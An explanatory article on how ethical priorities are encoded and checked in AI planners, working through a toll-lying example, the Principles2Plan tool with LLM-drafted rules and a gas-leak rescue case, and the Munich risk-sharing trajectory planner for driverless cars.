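# Ethical priorities in robot planning: how they are set and checked in driverless cars, elderly care and fire rescue

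## How a planner chooses, and where an ethical priority enters

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with deciding in advance what to do. A planner is software that searches for a sequence of actions, called a plan, that leads from the present situation to a goal. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel pointed out in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019) that planning research had long aimed mainly at finding a plan that works, or the best one by some measure such as cost. They argued that once such systems make decisions that matter to people, the ethical consequences of a plan deserve attention too. An ethical priority is a number, ranking or rule that a designer adds to the planner so that a value such as honesty or privacy counts when it compares plans. Researchers have tried this for driverless cars, for robots that look after elderly people, and for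 firefighting and rescue.

### What the planner works with

Most of this work uses PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998 and is the standard language for describing planning problems. Helmert's *An Introduction to PDDL* uses the example of a robot with two arms that has to carry four balls from one room to another. The description is split into two files. One lists the properties that can be true or false (this ball is in that room, the left arm is free) and the actions. The other lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal.

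Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can do it, and effects, which hold afterwards. To pick up a ball, the robot must be in the same room as the ball and have a free arm. Afterwards the arm holds the ball and is no longer free. The planner finds the order of the actions by searching through the situations they can produce, because neither file contains instructions for solving the problem.

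Usually, many plans reach the goal. Helmert's robot can use both arms to carry the balls two at a time, which takes 11 actions, or carry them one at a time, which takes 15. To make the planner prefer one plan to another, the person who models the problem assigns each action an action cost, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total. If every action has a cost of 1, the planner chooses the 11-action plan. Action costs can represent time or fuel, but they can also represent ethical concerns, such as whether the robot tells a lie.

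### The toll example

*Explaining ethical planning using ASP* (Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, 2020) gives a problem small enough to work through by hand, written in answer set programming (ASP), a kind of logic programming. A driverless car has to get its passengers from their house to a hospital as fast as possible. It can take a slow side road or a fast highway. To reach the highway, it must present an identity at a toll barrier. If it presents its own, it has to pay a fine, but a false one opens the barrier without a fine.

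In planning terms, the car starts at the house with the barrier closed, and the goal is to be at the hospital. Driving onto the highway has the precondition that the barrier is open. Presenting either identity opens it, but presenting the true one also has the effect that the car is fined, and presenting the false one that the car has lied. The planner represents lying only as a true-or-false variable that the modeller named "lied" and tied to one action. If the modeller had left it out, no later setting could make honesty affect the choice of plan.

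Jedwabny and colleagues then gave values to four outcomes: +10 for reaching the hospital, +5 for taking the highway, −6 for being fined and −2 for lying. Three plans reach the goal.

| Plan | Hospital | Highway | Fine | Lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side road | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Highway, true identity | +10 | +5 | −6 | 0 | 9 |
| Highway, false identity | +10 | +5 | 0 | −2 | 13 |

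These values are to be maximized, whereas a planner normally minimizes a cost. The values can be converted to costs by subtracting each plan's total from 15, the best conceivable total, which would be for a trip by highway with neither a fine nor a lie. The side road then has a cost of 5, the honest highway trip 6 and the dishonest one 2, which keeps the plans in the same order of preference.

So the car lies, although its designers marked lying as bad. The highway's value of 5 outweighs the −2 for lying.

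Each total applies to a whole plan, and Lindner and colleagues explain why it should. Along the dishonest route, the running total goes from 0 at the house to −2 at the barrier, then to 3 on the highway and 13 at the hospital. Along the honest route, it drops to −6 before it recovers. Both ways of opening the barrier lower the total at that step, so a rule against any action that lowers the total would keep the car off the highway. Judging the plan as a whole lets a later gain offset an earlier loss. But their version of the sum counts only what is true at the end, so the modeller has to record any act that should count in a variable that stays true until then. A lie told at the toll counts because the "lied" variable is still true when the car reaches the hospital.

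### A ban, a weight or a ranking

The bluntest way to stop the lie is a hard constraint, a condition that no acceptable plan may break. Jedwabny and colleagues include one in their model that prohibits any situation in which the car has lied. This rules out the third plan. Of the remaining two, the side road wins by 10 to 9, so the car avoids the toll. If the fine were below 5, the car would take the highway and pay.

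Another option is to leave the lie possible but increase the penalty for it. The penalty is a weight, a number that sets how much one consideration counts against the others in a sum. With a penalty of *p*, the dishonest plan is worth 15 − *p*, so it beats the side road's 10 only when *p* is below 5. Five is therefore the threshold weight, the value at which the planner's choice switches from one plan to the other (at exactly 5 the two plans tie). Raising the penalty from 2 to 4 doesn't change the route, raising it from 4 to 6 does, and raising it from 6 to 600 has no further effect.

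PDDL has supported such weights since version 3.0, which introduced the soft goal, a condition that the planner tries to meet but may leave unmet for a stated penalty. An example on Planning.wiki, a reference site for the language, adds a penalty of 10 if a delivery plan fails to visit London before Glasgow and 5 if the lorry does not end at its depot. If the planner can meet only one of these goals and the plans are otherwise equal, it will visit London before Glasgow and let the lorry end somewhere other than its depot.

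Soft goals need no special planner, however. Keyder and Geffner's *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* showed how to rewrite them as ordinary action costs. The planner must add an extra action for each soft goal before it may finish. This action has zero cost if the goal holds and a cost equal to the stated penalty if it does not. On problems from an international planning competition, cost-based planners did better with the rewritten versions than specialised planners did with the originals. A general-purpose planner can therefore take an ethical goal such as honesty into account without any change to its search.

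The remaining method uses no sums. In a strict priority order, which the technical literature calls lexicographic, a lower consideration counts only when all higher ones are tied. If honesty ranks first, the dishonest plan loses to both of the others, however much the highway is worth. The side road and the honest highway plan tie on honesty, so the next consideration decides between them. If that consideration is avoiding a fine, the car takes the side road. If it is speed, the car takes the highway and pays the fine, which is the plan with the lowest total of the three.

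Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) developed a planning framework of this kind in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*. They see an advantage in having a single value, or set of values, always decide between two plans, because a person who asks why the robot preferred one can get a short answer. A sum is harder to explain because every term contributes. They concede that their system copes less well with values that a plan can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. The risk of a collision, unlike honesty at a toll, is a matter of degree, and a strict order that treats every tiny difference in risk as decisive would never let lower-ranked values count.

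Banning dishonest plans and ranking honesty as the top priority have the same effect as long as an honest plan exists. Suppose, though, that the side road is closed and the barrier rejects the car's true identity. With the ban, the planner returns no plan and the passengers stay at home, whereas with the ranking it returns the dishonest plan, because no available plan does better on honesty.

### The same choice on a road

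For a moving car the plan is a trajectory, meaning its path and speed over the next seconds, and the planner recomputes it continually. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, begin with a cost that has nothing ethical in it:

$$J = C_1 \sum_{i} e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_{j} |\delta(j+1) - \delta(j)|$$

Here *e* is the distance between the car and its desired path at each moment, *δ* is the steering angle, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are weights. A larger *C*₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from the desired path. Gerdes and Thornton would make avoiding collisions a constraint rather than add a term with an enormous weight for hitting a pedestrian. One reason is that penalties that differ by orders of magnitude can make the calculation unstable and produce abrupt or extreme commands. Another is that nobody really means that a collision is a million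 times as bad as a jerk of the wheel.

Traffic law is a harder case. In Gerdes and Thornton's simulations, a car on a two-lane road meets an obstacle in its lane. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and blocks the road. If they are soft constraints, it can go round. Where the road allows passing, a low cost on crossing the centre line lets the car use the other lane, but only when there is no oncoming traffic, because the constraint against collisions still applies. Where the other lane is too dangerous, the car can use the shoulder if that is safe. Gerdes and Thornton observe that human drivers already treat many traffic rules as costs, and that a robot that did not might hold up everyone else.

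They also describe what to do when no trajectory satisfies every constraint. The software then replaces the constraints with very high penalties, higher for some than for others, and violates them as little as it can. A rule that is normally absolute is therefore weighed against other rules in an emergency, and someone must have chosen its weight beforehand.

### Why priorities change from case to case

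The toll example has one lie penalty and one trip, but the same ethical concern can favour different actions on different trips. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025), which presents a prototype that helps people write ethical rules for a planner, gives the example of an unauthorised shortcut. Concern for people's welfare may justify the shortcut when a passenger urgently needs a doctor. On a leisure trip, the same concern favours following the standard traffic rules, because the shortcut would add risk for no good reason.

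The toll example works in much the same way. Suppose that on a leisurely outing the faster road is worth 1 instead of 5. With the original penalty of 2, the dishonest plan totals 9 and the side road 10, so the car takes the side road. In an emergency that makes the highway worth 12, the same penalty gives totals of 10 for the side road, 16 for the honest highway and 20 for the dishonest one, so the car chooses the dishonest plan. If the penalty is above 6, it drives up to the barrier and accepts the fine instead. The threshold weight is therefore 1 on the leisurely outing, 5 in the original case and 6 in the emergency. No single penalty has the same effect on all three trips unless it is high enough to act as a ban. This is a practical reason for case-level priorities, which are weights or ranks set for one planning problem rather than for the robot in general.

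Some philosophers hold the particularist view that ethical theories are rules of thumb and that each situation needs its own judgement, as Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) describe in *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field.

If a priority can be adjusted, people might adjust it until it has no effect. Grandi and colleagues address this problem with the example of a robot that carries blood around a hospital. When a person stands in its way, the robot can ask and wait, or sound an air horn. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, its second is never to annoy anyone, and its goal is to arrive without delay. On a routine delivery the goal ranks below both values, so the robot asks. On an urgent delivery to surgery the goal ranks above avoiding annoyance, so the robot sounds the horn. Near the operating theatre the horn counts as dangerous, so the robot asks there even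 when the delivery is urgent. Grandi and colleagues recommend allowing only these two rankings, so that the goal never ranks above safety, however urgent the delivery. They had worked this out on paper but not yet on a robot. The approach is still sensible, because whoever handles the case can move the priority only within limits that somebody else has set.

### Who chose the numbers, and how to check them

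In the toll example, Jedwabny and colleagues picked +10, +5, −6 and −2 to illustrate a method, and nothing about tolls or hospitals dictates these values. Lindner and colleagues also treat the moral values as given in the planning problem and leave the modeller to keep them consistent. This approach is hardly adequate for a car on a public road. Gerdes and Thornton hope that writing priorities as costs and constraints will let programmers, regulators and road users discuss them openly.

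The survey by Zhong and colleagues separates the question of who should set a number from whether the number has its intended effect. A regulator with the authority to set the lie penalty could set it at 4, expecting this to discourage lying, and the car would still lie. To test a setting's effect, one can run the same planner on the same problem twice, changing only that setting. If the ban at the toll is removed, the car switches from the side road to the dishonest highway route, which shows that the ban had kept it honest.

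A single pair of runs can still mislead, because a penalty can lead to the same choice as a ban. If a penalty of 5.5 replaces the ban on lying, the car still takes the side road, which scores 10 against 9.5 for lying. If the side road is then closed, the car with the ban pays the fine, but the car with the penalty lies, because lying scores 9.5 and paying the fine scores 9.

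## Principles2Plan: rating ethical features from 1 to 5

In the toll example, researchers wrote the ethical values into the model by hand, which is slow and has to be repeated whenever a new situation calls for different values. Principles2Plan, the University of New South Wales prototype that the unauthorised shortcut example came from, uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to draft ethical rules for one planning problem. A person corrects the rules and rates the importance of each ethical concern from 1 to 5. An ordinary planner then searches for a plan.

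Zhong and colleagues published the prototype in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference. As far as they know, no earlier system helps users turn ethical principles into rules for this kind of planner. The most similar tool they mention, a 2025 system by Favier and colleagues, also uses a language model to translate plain-language instructions into PDDL, but it is designed for constraints in general, not ethics specifically. Principles2Plan comes with example problems about autonomous vehicles, elderly care, and firefighting and rescue, so people can try it without first writing their own planning problem.

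### From principles to a plan

The interface has four pages. On the first, the user uploads the two PDDL files that describe the problem and enters the starting situation, any assumptions, and the ethical principles that should apply, such as privacy or beneficence (doing good to people). The assumptions matter because PDDL files often contain only what the planner needs to reach the goal. A file for a rescue robot may record that a gas valve is open but not that people live next door. Without that information, a language model is unlikely to write a rule that protects the neighbours.

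The user can choose the language model, which then writes rules in plain English. Each rule has one or more ethical features, meaning good or bad characteristics such as dishonesty. On the second page, the user reads the rules and the model's reason for each one, and can add, delete or reword rules. The user then rates each feature from 1 to 5. The page highlights whether each feature is positive or negative.

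Next, the language model translates the finished rules into PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL with constructs for ethics. The third page shows this code beside the English rules for the user to compare. A conventional program then turns the code into ordinary PDDL with action costs, using a method from Jedwabny's doctoral thesis, *A preference-based approach to machine ethics for automated planning* (2022). The planner Fast Downward, which accepts PDDL problems from any field, searches for a plan. It also runs on the original files without the rules, and the fourth page shows the two plans side by side.

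The language model therefore never picks the plan itself, but it can still affect the result by drafting bad rules or by writing code that does not match them. Anyone who knows the situation can check the English rules for mistakes, but checking the code takes someone who can read PDDL.

### How an ethical rule reaches the planner

The concept of an ethical rule comes from *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (Jedwabny, 2021). An ethical rule gives a plan an ethical feature when a certain action or situation occurs under certain conditions. At the toll, a rule could make a plan dishonest if the car presents a false identity. A separate rating sets how much that dishonesty matters. The rating can change from trip to trip while the rule stays the same, so the ratings in Principles2Plan are case-level priorities.

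Jedwabny designed the construct to capture several ethical theories and combine their strengths. A rule can attach a feature to an outcome, such as neighbours breathing gas, which suits theories that judge an action only by its consequences. A rule can also attach a feature to an action, such as telling a lie, which suits theories that hold certain actions to be wrong in themselves. Both kinds of rule produce features, so the planner can weigh them in the same comparison. The 2020 toll model, by contrast, used separate devices for numerical values and prohibitions.

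A standard planner has no built-in way to represent ethical features, but Jedwabny showed that planning problems with ethical rules can be converted into problems with soft goals. In the basic encoding, each feature becomes a variable that starts as false and switches to true when the conditions of a rule hold. The soft goal is for the variable to be false at the end of the plan if the feature is bad, and true if it is good. Keyder and Geffner's method can then turn these soft goals into action costs.

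The planner ends up minimizing this total:

$$\text{total} = \text{ordinary action costs} + \sum_{\substack{\text{bad features}\\ \text{present}}} c(f) + \sum_{\substack{\text{good features}\\ \text{absent}}} c(f)$$

Here *c*(*f*) is the cost attached to feature *f*. Fast Downward does not accept negative action costs, so a good feature cannot be given a negative cost when it is present. Instead, a cost is added when it is absent.

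Like the "lied" variable at the toll, each of these variables must stay true once it becomes true. Otherwise a robot could avoid the penalty for endangering the neighbours by shutting the gas valve after the rescue. PDDL 3.0 offers another way to prevent this, because its soft goals can also refer to states that a plan passes through before the end. Percassi and Gerevini (2019), in *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, proposed and tested a method for converting planning problems with such conditions into problems without them.

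### A gas leak, worked through

The following example does not come from the prototype. It assumes a penalty of 1 for each step and a penalty of ten times the rating for each bad feature.

A rescue robot arrives at a building where a person is trapped upstairs and gas is leaking into the homes next door. Plan A has six steps: the robot enters, climbs the stairs, searches the floor, frees the person, carries them down and leaves. Plan B has nine steps: the robot enters, goes down to the basement, shuts the gas valve, comes back up and then continues as in plan A. Under one rule, a plan has the feature "exposure" if the robot begins its search while the valve is open, so plan A has exposure. Under another, a plan has the feature "delay" if the robot goes to the valve before it has reached the trapped person, so plan B has delay.

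| Ratings | Plan A: search first | Plan B: valve first | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical rules | 6 | 9 | A |
| Delay 4, exposure 3 | 6 + 30 = 36 | 9 + 40 = 49 | A |
| Delay 4, exposure 4 | 6 + 40 = 46 | 9 + 40 = 49 | A |
| Delay 4, exposure 5 | 6 + 50 = 56 | 9 + 40 = 49 | B |

Raising the exposure rating from 3 to 4 doesn't change the plan, but raising it from 4 to 5 makes the robot go to the valve first. The threshold is 4.3, and users can enter only whole numbers. With these costs, the feature with the higher rating always determines the plan, and the plan's length matters only when the ratings are equal.

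With delay at 4 and exposure at 3, the rules added 30 to one plan and 40 to the other but didn't change which plan had the lower total. The fourth page of the interface would therefore show the same plan twice, and a user might wrongly conclude that the rules had no effect on the calculation.

The wording of a rule can matter more than its rating. Suppose the language model had drafted the exposure rule with the words "unless the robot has warned the neighbours", and the robot can broadcast a warning in one step. The robot could then warn them, search first and leave the valve open. This plan has seven steps and no bad feature, so its total is 7. Plan A totals at least 16 even with exposure rated 1, and plan B at least 19 even with delay rated 1, so the planner would choose the new plan whatever ratings the user gave. Whether a warning is enough is an ethical question, since some neighbours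 may be asleep or unable to walk, but here a few words in a draft would have decided it. The planner could choose the warning only because the user's PDDL file included that action, as ethical rules change how the planner compares plans without adding to what the robot can do.

Overlapping rules cause a different problem. A language model might draft one rule against exposing neighbours to gas and another against failing to protect bystanders, which here describe the same harm. If the user rates both at 3 and delay at 4, plan A's penalty is 66 and plan B's is 49. The robot goes to the valve first because the harm to the neighbours is counted twice, even though the user rated delay above either of the other concerns. A user who checks each rule separately may miss the overlap, so the rules have to be read together.

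### The missing formula

The factor of ten in this example is arbitrary. Zhong and colleagues explain that the rules become action costs, but they do not give the formula that turns a rating into a cost. This is a serious gap for anyone choosing a rating, because the same ratings can lead to different plans under different formulas.

Suppose each feature adds its rating, rather than ten times its rating, to a plan's total. With delay rated 4 and exposure 5, plan A then totals 11 and plan B 13, so the robot searches first. Plan B needs three extra steps, and a one-point difference in the ratings outweighs them only if each point adds more than 3 to the total. If it adds less, rating exposure 5 no longer sends the robot to the valve, although it did in the table.

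The formula also determines whether several minor concerns can outweigh a major one. Suppose that while the gas is flowing, the robot has to avoid the stairs and go up through a neighbour's flat. The user rates this intrusion at 2, exposure at 3 and delay at 4. With a penalty of ten per point, plan A totals 6 + 30 + 20 = 56 and plan B totals 49, so the two lesser concerns together outweigh the greater one. Now suppose that each rating is an exponent of ten, so that the penalty is 100 for a 2, 1,000 for a 3 and 10,000 for a 4. Plan A totals 1,106 and plan B 10,009, so the robot searches first. With steps that large, the ratings work almost like a strict priority order. Either formula could be reasonable, but a user who gives delay a 4 needs to know whether two lesser concerns can override it.

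A rating from 1 to 5 also can't rule out a harm completely. At ten per point, a rating of 5 counts the same as 50 extra steps. If the valve were so far away that plan B took 60 steps, the planner would leave the neighbours exposed, even with no rule about delay, because that plan's total would be only 56. Ruling out the harm would require writing a hard constraint into the planning files.

### What the evaluation measured

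The language model's part of the work has been evaluated once, by Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2026) in *Generation of Ethical Rules Using Large Language Models*. They tested the process behind Principles2Plan on nine scenarios from three domains. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a version of Meta's Llama that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained further on answers from its larger R1 model and released in January 2025.

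For the English rules, the average similarity to reference rules was 0.82. The measure was Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

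A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that the sentences have little to do with each other. A score of 0.82 suggests that the model mostly wrote about the right subjects. It is weaker evidence that the rules were right, because similar sentences can give opposite instructions. "Shut the valve before searching for the person" and "search for the person before shutting the valve" contain nearly the same words, so they would probably score high on a measure of this kind, even though the order is what matters to a planner.

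Even a perfect score would show only that the model's rules matched the reference rules. Two experienced firefighters might write different but defensible rules for the same gas leak, so it would help to know how closely experts' rules match each other. If two experts typically reach 0.8, the model's 0.82 is as good as anyone could expect, but if they reach 0.95, the model's rules could be improved.

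Zhong, Song and Pagnucco also report that generating the PDDL-Ethical code succeeded in 82.2% of cases "with minimal manual edits". These cases must be smaller units than the nine scenarios, such as repeated attempts at each one, since seven out of nine is 77.8% and eight out of nine is 88.9%. The manual edits matter more, because the successes include code that a person had to repair, and the rate may be lower for users who cannot repair code. Even with this help, the process failed in more than one case in six.

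Tests with ordinary PDDL give an idea of what such repairs involve. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) found that Llama models were good at describing problems but had great difficulty with actions. Several other models left out the colon that PDDL requires before the word "action". Yet much of the code was nearly correct. A missing colon is harmless, because the planner rejects the file and someone who knows the language can fix it in seconds. Valid code with the wrong meaning is worse. If the model attached exposure to a closed valve instead of an open one, Fast Downward would run without an error message and penalize the wrong plan.

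Zhong and colleagues describe their results as "not exceptional" but promising, and they expect the current version to need more human intervention than later ones. Language models have improved a great deal since January 2025, so the same process would probably do better today than these figures suggest. Newer work such as *PDDLCoder* (2026) also addresses the coding step, using a language model as an agent to write PDDL for planning in general. Principles2Plan lets the user choose the model, so repeating the nine scenarios with a current one should not be difficult. Better code would not resolve the questions about the rules and ratings.

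### What nobody has measured yet

Neither figure concerns the ratings, and Zhong and colleagues report no user study, so we don't know whether two people would rate the same features alike, or whether one person would give the same ratings a week later. In the gas leak example, a one-point difference in a rating can decide whether the robot goes to the valve first. If three firefighters all rate delay 4 but rate exposure 3, 4 and 5, two of them get plan A and the third gets plan B.

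People who agree about priorities can also use the scale differently. In the version of the example with the neighbour's flat, at ten per point, suppose a sparing rater gives 2 to delay and 1 each to exposure and intrusion. Plan A totals 26 and plan B 29, so the robot chooses plan A and searches first. A more generous rater adds three points to everything, giving 5 to delay and 4 each to the others. Plan A now totals 86 and plan B 59, so the robot chooses plan B and goes to the valve first. The two raters put the concerns in the same order, with the same gaps between them, but they get different plans because plan A has two features and plan B has one. Raising every rating by a point therefore adds 20 to plan A and only 10 to plan B. Written descriptions of what each number means, with examples, would reduce this problem. Another remedy would be to ask people to choose between whole plans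 and work out the ratings from their choices.

It is also unknown whether the tool saves any work. It uses a language model because writing ethical rules by hand is laborious, but checking the rules and code takes work too. Zhong and colleagues raise this question but do not report any time measurements. A user study could ask some participants to write rules from scratch and others to correct a draft, then compare the time taken and the resulting rules. It should also count the rules that participants missed, because a reader is less likely to notice a missing rule than a badly worded one.

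The side-by-side display shows whether the ethical rules changed the plan, but not whether they made it better, which is the most important question. Someone has to judge that by a standard other than the rules themselves. Experienced rescuers could do this by comparing the two plans without being told which one used the rules. Fast Downward can either search until it proves that a plan is optimal or stop sooner with a reasonably good one, and Zhong and colleagues do not specify which setting they use. If it stops sooner, some of the difference between the two plans may be due to the search and not to the rules.

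### Who gives the ratings

Zhong and colleagues designed the tool for experts in ethically sensitive fields, researchers in robotics and AI ethics, and anyone interested in the subject. But using it requires a basic understanding of planning and familiarity with both PDDL and PDDL-Ethical. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their intended users are unlikely to have this knowledge, and leave the problem for future work.

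So using the tool requires two kinds of expertise that few people have together. A fire officer can judge how dangerous it is to leave a gas valve open for another ten minutes, but probably can't tell whether the code expresses the rule correctly. A programmer can check the code, but has no special knowledge of gas leaks and no authority to decide how much risk the neighbours should bear. The officer could approve the rules and ratings in English and leave the programmer to check the translation, but would then have to trust the programmer on a point that affects people's safety. Small test cases could make that trust more reasonable. The programmer could show the officer which plan the robot chooses when the valve is open, when it is already closed and when nobody lives next door, and the officer could judge the plans without reading any code.

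Expertise doesn't settle who should have the final say, either. The survey of machine ethics by Zhong and colleagues lists who should define "ethical" among the field's significant open questions. In the gas leak, the trapped person and the neighbours have the most at stake and their interests conflict, but neither would choose the ratings. An expert who rates delay 4 and exposure 5 is deciding between them, even if the page presents the task as setting two numbers.

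An officer at a rescue could also hardly take the time to read through a list of rules and a page of code while someone is trapped upstairs. A fire service would more likely prepare the rules and ratings in advance for a type of incident, such as a gas leak in an occupied building, and let the officer adjust a few ratings on the spot. Prepared ratings are less exact, since whoever sets them does not know how many neighbours are at home or how badly the trapped person is hurt, but several people can discuss them and test them on past incidents. The service could also limit the officer's choices, as Grandi and colleagues proposed for their hospital robot, for example by never allowing the rating for exposure to go below 3. Principles2Plan, as its developers describe it, lets a user set any feature to any value from 1 to 5.

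## The Munich driving planner: sharing risk among road users

On a road, a small change of position can shift risk from one person to another, whereas in the gas leak example a plan either exposed the neighbours or didn't. If a driverless car passes between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right, moving further left makes the cyclist safer but makes the car more likely to hit the much heavier truck, endangering its passengers. No position in the lane removes the risk for everyone, so whoever programs the car also decides how to share it out.

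*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that makes this choice with explicit formulas. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in February 2023. The researchers, at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), worried that carmakers have a commercial reason to favour their own passengers, who prefer a car that protects them whatever the risk to others. The extra risk could then fall on vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle body around them.

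The planner makes the same calculation on a quiet street as in an emergency. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025), which describes a driving agent trained with a similar measure of risk, gives a good reason for this: traffic safety depends mostly on the combined effect of everyday choices, such as how closely to follow another car, while public debate concentrates on rare dilemmas.

### From many trajectories to one

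Ten times a second, the planner generates a set of candidate trajectories for the next two seconds. Each combines a sideways position with a speed, so one candidate might drift half a metre to the left while another stays in the middle and brakes. For every candidate, the planner then estimates the risk to each road user, which is the probability of a collision, *p*, multiplied by the harm it would do, *H*:

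$$R = p \times H$$

A neural network predicts where the other road users will be, with a spread of possible positions around the most likely one. The planner adds up the probabilities of the positions that would overlap with the car. Because *p* and *H* change from moment to moment, the planner uses the highest value of their product along the trajectory.

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how much the collision would change a person's speed. When road user A collides with road user B, the change for A is

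$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B\,u}{m_A + m_B}, \qquad u^2 = v_A^2 - 2\,v_A v_B \cos\alpha + v_B^2$$

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed, *α* is the angle between their directions of travel and *u* is their speed relative to each other. Suppose a car of 1,500 kg, driving at 10 metres per second, runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is riding at 5 metres per second. The cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by only 0.3. A second formula turns this change into harm:

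$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, so that *H* approximates the probability of a serious injury. They fitted one curve for people inside vehicles and a steeper one for vulnerable road users. They left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

The planner next sorts the candidate trajectories into four levels. From lowest to highest, these are trajectories that the car physically can't follow, those that would lead to a collision, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones. The planner chooses only from the highest level that contains a trajectory, so it can exceed the risk limit only when there is no valid trajectory.

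Within the top level, the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest total cost:

$$J_{\text{total}} = J_{\text{risk}} + J_{\text{mobility}} + J_{\text{comfort}}$$

When no valid trajectory exists, it drops travel time and comfort from the sum and minimizes the risk cost alone.

In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, Geisslinger (2024) simulates a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit on risk, the car overtakes because the penalty for driving slowly outweighs the risk. With a limit of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter, even though it has no explicit rule about overtaking.

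### Four principles in one sum

The risk cost combines four principles. In the thesis, it reads:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n} J_R$$

The *w*s are weights, *n* is the number of road users, and the four terms are:

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} R_i \qquad\qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|$$

$$J_M = \Big(\max_i H_i\Big)^{\gamma} \qquad\qquad J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$$

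*J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk per road user. The B stands for Bayes, after the Bayes principle in the ethics of risk. *J*<sub>E</sub>, where E stands for equality, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.

*J*<sub>M</sub> represents the maximin principle, which gives priority to the worst-off. Geisslinger and colleagues take the principle from the political philosopher John Rawls. The term counts only the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Because it leaves out the probability, which is usually tiny, it would far outweigh the other terms without the exponent *γ* to shrink it. With a *γ* of 10, a harm of 0.5 becomes about 0.001.

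The maximin principle ignores probability, which can lead to odd choices. Geisslinger compares an option in which two people are certain to suffer harms of 0.6 and 0.5 with one in which each has a 50% chance of a harm of 1.0. The second option has a lower total risk and spreads it equally, but the maximin principle selects the first because its worst possible harm is lower.

The term *J*<sub>R</sub> accounts for responsibility. Each road user gets a value *r*, from 0 to just under 1, for how far they are responsible for the danger. A cyclist who rides through a red light would get a higher *r*, so the planner would give less weight to the cyclist's risk. Drivers of motor vehicles always get a small *r*, because their vehicles bring more danger into traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the term will also discourage people from stepping in front of driverless cars because they know the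 cars will stop. They leave the actual values of *r* open.

The formula for the risk cost in the 2022 preprint has a misprint. It subtracts *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub>, which would cancel out the total-risk term, instead of the responsibility term described in the text. The thesis has the correct term and also divides it by *n*. With the division, a road user's risk counts at (1 − *r*) times its normal value in the total-risk part, so it can shrink but never turn negative. Without it, in a scene with ten road users, a risk *R* would add 0.1*R* to the average, and an *r* of 0.2 would subtract 0.2*R*. That part of the sum would then reward the car for endangering a person who broke a rule.

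Judging responsibility from inside a car is also difficult. Geisslinger and colleagues mention a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape an attacker. The thesis also describes a driver who swerves to avoid a vehicle that the driverless car's sensors can't detect. The planner could wrongly assign responsibility to either of them for a danger that somebody else caused.

### The cyclist and the car

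A small example with only the total-risk and equality terms shows how the weights work. Suppose the truck is parked and empty, so that only the cyclist and the car's passenger are at risk. Trajectory A passes close to the cyclist, and trajectory B passes close to the truck. (Real risks are usually thousands of times smaller than these.)

| | Risk to cyclist | Risk to car | Average risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
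| Trajectory A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.09 |
| Trajectory B | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.060 | 0 |

A planner that minimizes total risk chooses A and leaves the cyclist with ten times the passenger's risk. If total risk has a weight of 1 and equality a weight of *w*, the weighted sum is 0.055 + 0.09*w* for A and 0.060 for B. The two are equal when *w* is 0.005 / 0.09, or about 0.056. Above that weight, the planner chooses B and the car moves towards the truck.

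If the cyclist has jumped a red light and gets an *r* of 0.5, the risk to the cyclist counts half as much in the average. The costs become 0.03 + 0.09*w* for A and 0.045 for B, and the threshold for *w* rises to about 0.17. With an equality weight of 0.1, the planner would move over for a law-abiding cyclist but pass close to one who jumped the light.

A high weight on equality can also favour raising one person's risk without lowering anyone else's, which philosophers call the levelling-down problem. If the passenger's risk in trajectory A rises from 0.01 to 0.02 while the cyclist's stays at 0.10, the average rises by 0.005 and the gap shrinks by 0.01, so the change lowers the risk cost when *w* is above 0.5. The same threshold applies with any number of road users when the planner raises the lowest risk in the scene. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weights in their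 published test, which puts equality at twice that threshold. The risk cost would therefore favour such a change, though travel time and the risk limit may often prevent it.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for comparing driving planners. Some scenarios are recordings of real traffic, and others were invented to be dangerous. The researchers compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimizes only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignores risk. Almost all the risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each planner.

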